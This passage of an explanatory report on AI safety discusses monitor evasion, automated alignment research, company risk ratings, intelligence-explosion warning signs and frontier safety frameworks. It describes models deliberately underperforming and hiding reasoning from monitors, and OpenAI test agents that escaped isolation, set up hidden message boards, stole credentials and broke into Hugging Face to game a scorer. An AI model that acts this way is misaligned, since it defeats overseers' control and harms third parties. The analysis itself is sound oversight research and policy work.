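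Developers can measure invariance by changing only the signs of a test, much as Anthropic did when it edited the evidence in the Mythos 5 transcript. This is harder in a long task, because an early change may alter everything the model does afterward. Developers also need to know which details the model treats as signs of a test.

### Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

If developers can't fully trust tests done before release, they can also watch a model while it works. Many recent models reason in writing before they act, producing a text called a chain of thought, and a monitoring program can check it for signs of bad intentions. This safeguard works only if the text reveals what the model is going to do.

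OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. This was good news for monitoring, because a model that can't easily change its written reasoning will have trouble keeping a plan out of view. The finding no longer holds for at least one model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The news site Forkast puts this control at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

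OpenAI also instructed Astra to try to get past its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform in tests of its abilities without being detected, and sometimes completed sabotage that the company's internal monitors missed. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the chain of thought.

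These experiments tested what Astra can do when told to, so they don't show that it would do the same unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. The company therefore thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, because a model has to write down more of its thinking when a task is hard.

Astra behaved better than Sol on OpenAI's other measures. It was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its tasks. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

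But if monitors have become less able to detect misbehaviour, flags may fall faster than misbehaviour does. Suppose, with invented figures, that Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 cases, while Astra misbehaves 80 times and the monitor catches 40. Flags have halved, but misbehaviour has fallen by only a fifth. OpenAI's monitors read a model's actions as well as its reasoning, which should make them harder to mislead, and Astra also did better in the company's other tests. But developers still need to recheck a monitor on each new model before they compare its counts across generations.

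Anthropic checked whether newly built monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught its cybersecurity incidents. They would have caught all but the Mythos 5 case, where they accepted the model's reasoning that the harm wasn't real. Anthropic's other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the filters in Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, would have blocked the three main incidents.

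Future model designs could further weaken monitoring. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing more text. A model built this way could write down less of its thinking and do more of it in numbers that nobody can read. The experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. He urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

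Chan and colleagues likewise write that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and they don't think anyone has worked out how to use AI reliably for oversight. This is the kind of failure described in the previous section, where a new ability undermines an unchanged safeguard. OpenAI noticed the change and published it, but a company that had relied on the earlier finding without repeating the test would have overestimated how much its monitors could detect.

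### Can a weaker model train a stronger one?

Other experiments are more encouraging. In one line of work, researchers study whether people could train systems that know more than they do. Nobody can test this directly with a superintelligence, so researchers have a weaker AI model stand in for the human supervisor and train a stronger model. Researchers at OpenAI introduced this experiment, called weak-to-strong supervision, in 2023.

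The weak model gives the strong one training examples, some of which have the wrong answers. If the strong model simply copied its teacher, it would learn the mistakes too. The hope is that it will work out what the teacher was trying to convey and do better than the teacher could. Researchers measure success as the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

*gap recovered = (strong model after weak supervision − weak model) / (strong model's best − weak model)*

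The strong model's best is its score when researchers train it on correct answers. For example, if the weak model scores 60 and the strong model's best is 80, recovering 23% of the gap means scoring 64.6, and recovering 97% means scoring 79.4.

Those two percentages come from a study Anthropic published in April 2026. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days and recovered 97%, for about $18,000. The copies proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and revised their methods. Anthropic concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical.

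Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents its work as relevant to whether alignment research can keep up with AI progress and to how people could align models smarter than themselves. The result is stronger evidence on the first question. Claude made rapid progress because the researchers already had correct answers and could score each attempt. If a superhuman system were working on questions that nobody else could answer, people couldn't calculate the strong model's best performance, so they wouldn't know whether they had recovered 97% of the gap or 23%.

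The experiment also tests whether a strong model can learn what a teacher intends despite the teacher's honest mistakes. A model that understood what its supervisor wanted, but intended to stop cooperating later, could still get an excellent score. Weak-to-strong supervision therefore does more to address the problem of checking answers that people don't understand than to address the treacherous turn.

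### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, flattery, seeking power, inventing facts and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). For each, they had five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for a training method that would reduce the problem in a small open model.

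Each automated researcher read the literature, proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The researcher then received its score, looked at what the others had tried and started again. This cycle repeated until progress stopped, for at most 48 hours.

On each benchmark, a method's score was the fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that it closed. The experimenters combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so a method couldn't win by doing very well on one test of deception and ignoring the others. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The experimenters also rejected any method that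 clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The experimenters took precautions against cheating. The automated researchers never saw the benchmark questions, and the operating system blocked their access to one additional benchmark. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have had the same blind spots as the researchers it was checking, but the additional benchmark was a check that did not depend on the monitor.

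For all ten failures, the best-scoring method improved on the original model's score on the hidden benchmark. The improvements remained when the experimenters applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of those the automated researchers had worked on. The methods also improved on the original models in nearly all comparisons on Petri, which tests a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results are direct, if modest, examples of a safeguard carrying over to a stronger system.

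The methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. A 4.7-fold increase in model size is also small compared with the differences between several generations of leading models, and the original models had only about two to seven billion weights. In a further experiment, automated researchers reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion weights. But they optimised the Petri score directly, so it was no longer an independent test.

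For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who could spend up to eight hours on them. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This result is less decisive than it looks, because the people couldn't see how their ideas had performed and improve them. The automated team's result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that people choose what to measure, AI systems search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

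If this works in practice, it could greatly shorten the safeguard cycle. In this study, trying a new training method on a known failure took hours, and the automated researchers cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. A safety team that had to fix ten familiar problems on every new model could do far more before the next model arrived.

Somebody still has to discover the problem and build a good test for it. Chen and colleagues found that optimising against a single benchmark didn't produce an improvement that carried over, so automated researchers may need several different tests before they can do much about a new failure. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic had no benchmark for the relevant mixture of real and simulated evidence until after the incident. Nobody knew to ask the automated researchers to work on the fault, though they might well have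 reduced it quickly.

Relying on teams of AI agents for this work also carries some danger. In a separate study, Anthropic found that such teams produced more effective solutions than individual agents but less aligned ones. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also acting as a group. Chen and colleagues chose work that a benchmark could score partly because automated researchers are riskier on tasks where flawed human judgment might let their errors through. Those harder tasks include much of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

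### What Anthropic's risk ratings rest on

Companies have to combine this mixed evidence into a decision about each model. Anthropic does this partly by giving a verbal rating of the risk from misalignment. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the rating from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. In July it rated the risk from Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*).

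By the time of Opus 5.5 in September, the rating had changed from "very low" to "low", even though the new model had better audit scores than Opus 5. Anthropic had reached the July rating by comparing one model with another, but it took the September rating from its August Risk Report, which covers the company's models together. The company has also written that the cybersecurity incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of known alignment failures could be. The new rating may therefore reflect what Anthropic learned about its existing models more than anything about Opus 5.5.

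Anthropic based its July rating of Opus 5 on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low risk. It argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall, had no new worrying alignment properties, and gave no new reason for concern about its ability to act covertly, so it gave Opus 5 the same rating. The company also reported that attempts by Opus 5 to get around restrictions or gain improper access had appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored internally, and that these attempts had been aimed at completing a user's task.

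This comparison has held up fairly well. Opus 5 behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic later simulated the incident. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of the same underlying model, and that model had a more serious fault than the audits had revealed. Showing that a new model is no worse than an old one is reassuring only if the developers have judged the old one correctly.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a broader argument that resembles an engineering safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, their known faults should do little harm, and a severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some kinds of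 misalignment appeared.

Anthropic bases its claim about hidden misalignment on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line separately, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

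The combined strength of these four lines of evidence depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each alone divides the odds of hidden misalignment by three. Together they would divide the odds by 81 if they were independent, but might divide them by only three if the same well-concealed aim would go undetected by all four. Anthropic's evidence is probably somewhere between these extremes. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones both depend heavily on observing behaviour, while studying the training process gives it a partly separate check.

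The rating also relies more on hidden misalignment being absent than on people being able to contain it. Anthropic thinks safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does.

Anthropic lists several ways its assessment could be wrong. Its models might be better at acting covertly, or might recognise tests more often, than it believes. Some forms of misalignment might appear only in situations the company hasn't tried. A model's abilities and inclinations might also change suddenly with scale.

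That last possibility is especially important because every weaker model would produce reassuring test results before a treacherous turn. Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5, and on many of Anthropic's tests it was close to models the company already knew. During an intelligence explosion, two models 60 days apart could have much less in common, which would make the older one's results a poorer guide to the newer one.

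## Could an intelligence explosion begin before its builders notice?

If old test results stopped being a good guide to new models, developers would have to notice in time to respond. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought they might not. He imagined a researcher who had just set off runaway progress protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters".

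Vinge expected some warning that the event was approaching, as machines took over higher-level jobs and radical ideas became commonplace more quickly. But he could date it only roughly, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast could still come true, but a 25-year range is too wide to help anyone decide when to stop a particular training run.

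Developers might not know that a system had crossed a critical threshold, such as the point where AI research starts to accelerate itself or where a model could do irreversible harm. Precautions that someone has to decide to use, such as cutting a data centre's internet connection, would then go unused, but monitors that always run and limits that apply to every model would still be in place.

Or the builders might recognise what they had built, but have built it years sooner than they expected. They could still stop, but they wouldn't yet have the safety research, trained inspectors or laws they had been counting on.

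Finally, the builders might see the threshold coming and have no plan for it. If nobody has settled who can order a halt, or on what evidence, a company could spend a week arguing while its models keep running. This is the easiest problem to prevent, because a company can write and rehearse a plan long before it needs one.

### Smoke without a fire alarm

Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that there will be no unmistakable sign that everyone would agree to act on. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. Those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

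Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking foolish more than they fear the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky expects the signs of approaching AGI to be ambiguous. When a computer does something that seemed to require general intelligence, either AI has advanced or the task was easier than people thought. The first impressive tasks that computers manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Yudkowsky thought researchers learned mostly about chess from Deep Blue's victory over the world champion in 1997. He took AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, more seriously because it used more general methods, but he admitted that anyone could argue that Go had also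 turned out to be easy.

He also thought that leading researchers were waiting for signs that would come too late. Some said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, but they might not see that until it was almost finished. Others pointed to the difficulty of their own work as evidence that AGI was far off. But researchers at the frontier will always find their work hard, because companies pay them to do things that are only just possible.

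MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes a warning from Yudkowsky, who works at the research institute. He says that if people waited for agreement, they would at best act when it was "too late to help much", and on average would not act until it was essentially over.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools train them to. Developers could similarly choose a somewhat arbitrary milestone in advance and practise what they would do when a model reached it. This would make it easier to act on an ambiguous sign, but someone would still have to measure the milestone correctly.

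Yudkowsky may also have overestimated how long embarrassment would keep people quiet. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that automated AI research might soon trigger an intelligence explosion. But they added in a note that it is "tricky" to define an intelligence explosion precisely. Even people who are willing to warn publicly haven't agreed on what should prompt a warning.

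### Why forecasts miss

Experts have been badly wrong about when their own inventions would arrive. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he started one in Chicago.

Yudkowsky chose these examples because the experts were wrong, and he acknowledges that other people said "fifty years" and were right. He concludes that such estimates mostly reflect not knowing how to do something, which feels much the same whether the solution is two years away or sixty.

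Fermi's story also gives a reason to doubt that the builders would be surprised. By late 1942 he had worked out from smaller piles almost exactly when the full one would become critical. Yudkowsky agrees that by the last three months Fermi knew what was coming, while most other people had no idea. Researchers at the leading project should be the hardest people to surprise, provided they can measure something as informative as those smaller piles.

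AI researchers have had less information to base forecasts on. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that programs wouldn't reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best programs at the time scored 50% to 60%. Within a few months a new paper reported about 70%, which didn't disprove the prediction but made it look less safe.

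Longer forecasts are even less reliable. In a survey of 352 researchers that Yudkowsky cites, one group gave a 50% chance that within 121 years machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Another group, asked almost the same question about every task, gave 44 years. A commenter suggested that the first group may have given later dates because it had already answered questions about several easier occupations. A developer can't plan around an estimate that changes by 77 years when the question changes slightly.

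Even a perfect forecaster could be surprised by AGI. Another commenter compared progress to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that lands on 1. AGI could arrive with as little warning if it depends on a rare insight, but forecasters should be able to see it approaching if it depends on many small improvements.

At least some recent progress looks like many small improvements. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete by how long a human expert takes to do them. According to Chan and colleagues, this length doubled about every seven months at first, and about every three months since 2024.

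That change alone could make a company's plans badly out of date. Suppose that AI can now do tasks that take an expert eight hours, and that a three-month research project takes 500 hours. Going from eight hours to 500 requires about six doublings, which would take 42 months at the older rate and 18 at the newer one. A company that scheduled its safeguards by the older rate would have them ready two years late, even without a sudden jump in progress.

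Gradual gains can also produce a sudden change in what an AI is useful for. Suppose that a project has 50 steps, and that an error at any step ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish only 8% of its projects. At 99% it will finish 61%, and at 99.9% it will finish 95%. In the company's research department, the move from 95% to 99% could turn an assistant that needs constant help into one that usually works alone, even though the same move might seem minor on a test of single steps.

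An error is less likely to ruin a real project, because researchers and AI systems can notice it and go back. Developers who want to avoid being surprised should still test AI systems on whole projects as well as short tasks.

### Jumps and spare computing power

A sudden jump in a technology's performance can surprise the rest of the world without surprising its builders. Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, searched the history of technology for such jumps and found that large ones were uncommon but did happen. The atomic bomb, for example, released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any conventional explosive. Most of the world learned of it from the headlines about Hiroshima, but its builders had been working towards it for years.

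A hardware overhang, meaning spare computing power that a new method can use at once, is one way a jump might surprise the builders too. If a shortage of chips is holding AI back, it can improve only as fast as factories make more, but the chips may already be installed when somebody has an idea that AI was missing.

Vinge thought software would be the difficult part of building human-level machines, with many false starts, so the machines would probably not arrive until computers were substantially more powerful than the human brain. The first successful program might then work much faster than a person, or run in many copies, from its first day.

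In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and overtook the strongest existing chess program after a few hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. This showed how much a general method can do with enough hardware. But chess programs had been beating the best human players for years, so AlphaZero didn't take computer chess from below human level to far above it.

AI companies now have a great deal of computing power, perhaps enough at a single company to do the work of millions of researchers. A company could move many of its chips from serving customers to research much faster than it could build a new data centre.

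Better software also gets more out of the same chips. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of this. They think efficiency gains at the current pace could multiply a fully automated research workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

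An overhang could hide a threshold because developers usually test a model with limited computing resources. A single copy working for an hour might show nothing alarming, but a thousand copies sharing their results for a week might do far more. Something like this happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had let some of them use far more tokens for reasoning than its public products allow, and the agents pooled work across tests that were supposed to be separate.

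An overhang may cause smaller surprises now than when Vinge was writing, because companies put each new model onto their largest clusters almost immediately and so find out fairly early what it can do with a lot of computing power. A large overhang would probably require a method that used the same chips in a very different way.

### Ten weeks at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of a developer not knowing what its own AI agents were doing. The agents were working on hacking exercises from a test called ExploitGym. Their isolated machines could still reach a shared service for installing software, and the agents used it to leave each other messages.

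OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report from OpenAI give these dates.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–26 May | Started leaving messages for each other during training, then reached the internet | An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | Staff traced a security alert to the agents' message board but let the test continue |
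| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, made repairs and restarted cybersecurity tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and found Hugging Face passwords | Did not know that an attack was under way |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know about the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Had turned to OpenAI's own internal networks | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer after Hugging Face announced the attack |
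| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the test |
| 20–21 July | | Linked its agents to the attack, then announced it |

OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion at Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. On 17 July, it was still asking whether the attacker had taken any OpenAI data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

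Hugging Face noticed an attack by an AI system before the system's builder did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion run "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", which the company had detected largely with AI of its own. But Hugging Face couldn't tell whose system it was, and eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company hadn't identified the underlying model. For several days, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not its source, which was in the builder's own data centres.

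OpenAI had enough information to act much earlier. An internal team had seen both the message board and the internet access in late May, about eight weeks before the company understood what had happened. The responders in late June also knew about the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how important the agents' communication was. They blocked the routes they had found, and the agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed.

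The agents also reached some of the tools OpenAI would have needed to watch them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Such credentials could be very useful to an AI trying to stay hidden.

OpenAI's first explanation was also incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined the models' reasoning and found that they could already produce the answers (Forlini, 2026). The main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that the models could pass their answers off as legitimately obtained. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack didn't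 improve the models' scores.

Some of the causes were visible in the training data once OpenAI knew where to look. Unauthorised communication between agents had increased over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had also rewarded some agents for cheating. The agents rarely gave up, although 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

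The agents in this incident weren't building better versions of themselves, so it wasn't an intelligence explosion. A company would also have strong commercial reasons to notice if a model suddenly became much better at research, whereas it may have to search for misbehaviour. The incident is therefore evidence that developers can miss what their systems are doing, but weaker evidence that they would miss a large gain in ability.

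OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The most important result appeared outside the test, in a real company's systems, and OpenAI learned of it more than a week later. Developers can learn from a score how well a model does its assigned task and still not know what a group of its copies can do.

### What outsiders can see

If a company can miss this much, outsiders will usually know even less. Chan and colleagues note that companies use AI systems for their own research first, so they could automate a large part of their work before anyone else found out. Outsiders could look for an explosion by tracking AI's share of research contributions and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily publish some figures, but these are incomplete and uneven.

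Chan and colleagues write that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure. They cite, among other works, Kwon and Casper's *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (January 2026). This gap makes it harder for outsiders to correct a company's mistakes. A government that learns about a model only when the company releases it may already be several generations behind the models the company uses internally.

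At a briefing reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan said that models inside laboratories often run without the public versions' safeguards and haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing. Judging from the recent incidents, he thought the tests that companies publish before a release may not represent how the models have actually been used. He also said that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable". Better access to records won't help much if there are too many for people to read and the tools for reading them can't be trusted.

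The consequences of noticing late depend on how fast AI is improving. Nine days passed before OpenAI discovered its agents' role. If AI were improving ten times as fast, those nine days would bring about as much progress as three months do at today's pace. The eight weeks since the internal team's first observation would bring about a year and a half of progress, perhaps several generations of models.

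### Would there be no precautions at all?

A surprised developer would probably still have some precautions, but they might be designed for weaker systems. OpenAI had isolated its test machines, restricted their network access and installed monitoring, which raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The agents got around the barriers by combining previously unknown flaws, and staff didn't stop the testing for good after either of the first two alerts.

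OpenAI also had stronger precautions that it hadn't applied. On 21 July it said it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards because the test was meant to measure the models' full hacking ability. It later found that running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym.

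Even a reduction of that size might not be enough when many agents work together. Suppose half of 1,200 agents would attack without these measures, and one in 200 would with them. The number of attackers would fall from 600 to six. But a single agent found the first 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others, so six could still do serious damage.

Before the incident, OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what kind of behaviour to look for. Even so, it suggests that OpenAI's main failure was to exclude its most capable models from existing safeguards, which is easier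 to correct than having no safeguards.

Precautions built for weaker systems can still help a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a model must get past three independent barriers to escape and has a 60% chance of passing each. A single attempt would succeed about 22% of the time, instead of every time, as it would without barriers. But with ten independent attempts, the model would have about a 91% chance of escaping at least once. A swarm that can try hundreds of times and share what it learns would do better still. Old barriers therefore help most if attempts are limited or somebody stops the model after its first failure.

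Detection is much less useful than prevention when the harm is irreversible. OpenAI's late alert still helped because people could remove the agents' access, repair the servers and shut down the model. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model by 25 July. On a first critical try, an alert nine days late would be useless. A barrier that stopped the system from doing the harm could work even if nobody knew it had been needed.

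OpenAI has since made a plan. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff who let the test continue on 27 June because they didn't think they needed to stop it would have needed a good reason to let it run. But the rule takes effect only after an alert, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise one while its agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

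## Which precautions have AI companies and governments put in place in advance?

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule after its agents had broken into another company. AI companies have also written rules for dangers that haven't appeared yet, and some governments now require them to. In a frontier safety framework, a developer publishes rules for which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the think tank GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

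### Threshold, test, safeguard

Anthropic built its framework from if-then commitments, which require the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model passes a stated capability threshold. For example, a company might decide that once a model could help a biology student make a dangerous virus, the company will filter conversations on the subject and guard the model's weights against theft. It tests each new model for this ability. If a model has it, the company already knows what to do, because it decided earlier, when it had less to lose by being strict.

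The most important thresholds for an intelligence explosion concern AI that does AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) all contain such thresholds. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Company and version | Threshold | What the company must do |
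| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress | Improve security, log and analyse all critical development work, assess alignment, and publish its findings for outside review |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Meet a higher security standard |
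| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | AI fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost | Protect the weights better, and review a safety case before large-scale internal use |

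Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for an effective increase of nine times. Two such years in one would bring an increase of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Because of diminishing returns, making researchers twice as productive probably wouldn't double the pace.

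Of these rules, only OpenAI's "Critical" one explicitly requires the company to stop, and it may take effect late. If the company waits until new generations have been arriving in a fifth of the usual time for several months, an explosion will already have been under way for those months. OpenAI also gives an earlier indicator, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, but somebody has to recognise it. Anthropic's threshold allows the company to act when it expects a doubling, before observing one, which helps only if its forecasts are good.

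### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stronger policy, which it described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment. The company argued that risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still commits to some measures whatever its competitors do, but it now only recommends that the industry as a whole adopt the more demanding ones, such as security good enough to stop most governments from stealing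 a model.

Anthropic also promised to delay in two cases that depend on its competitors. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety at least matches theirs.

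These conditions will be hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic is one of four companies approaching the threshold within a few months of one another, and three have excellent safeguards but the fourth has poor ones. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic has no significant lead, and the second doesn't apply because of the fourth company's safeguards. The policy therefore wouldn't require Anthropic to pause. It could still choose to, as Anthropic (2026) made clearer in an April update, and by July it had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

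Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

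They were critical of the change at first but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. The second option would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer the third option because it is honest.

I accept this as a reason not to make a promise one expects to break, but it doesn't show that people are safer without the promise. Williams and Freund themselves note that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed governments to act. Publishing an admission that the risk is too high and then launching the model is unlikely to have the same effect. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their frameworks and cite Anthropic as the excuse.

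On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Had the model crossed that threshold, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models. Two weeks later, with its models close to the threshold, Anthropic dropped it in the new policy and kept only the higher threshold for dramatic acceleration. It didn't abandon the work, because it had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models without waiting for them to cross a threshold.

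In return, the new policy gives outsiders more information. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. If it decides that an internal model poses much greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. That would be quick enough at today's pace, but in the earlier illustration the fourth generation of AI lasts only six weeks, so outsiders might not read about a model until its successor was about to replace it.

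Williams and Freund also complain that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now request such a review at other times.

Anthropic has finished at least one of the precautions it promised for that threshold. Its goal was to find ways around its own biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that an automated system achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. This is a good use of the builders' advantage, since the company can now look for weaknesses before attackers do. But the system looks for ways people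 could misuse a model and doesn't test what goals the model itself might pursue.

### The pauses of 2026

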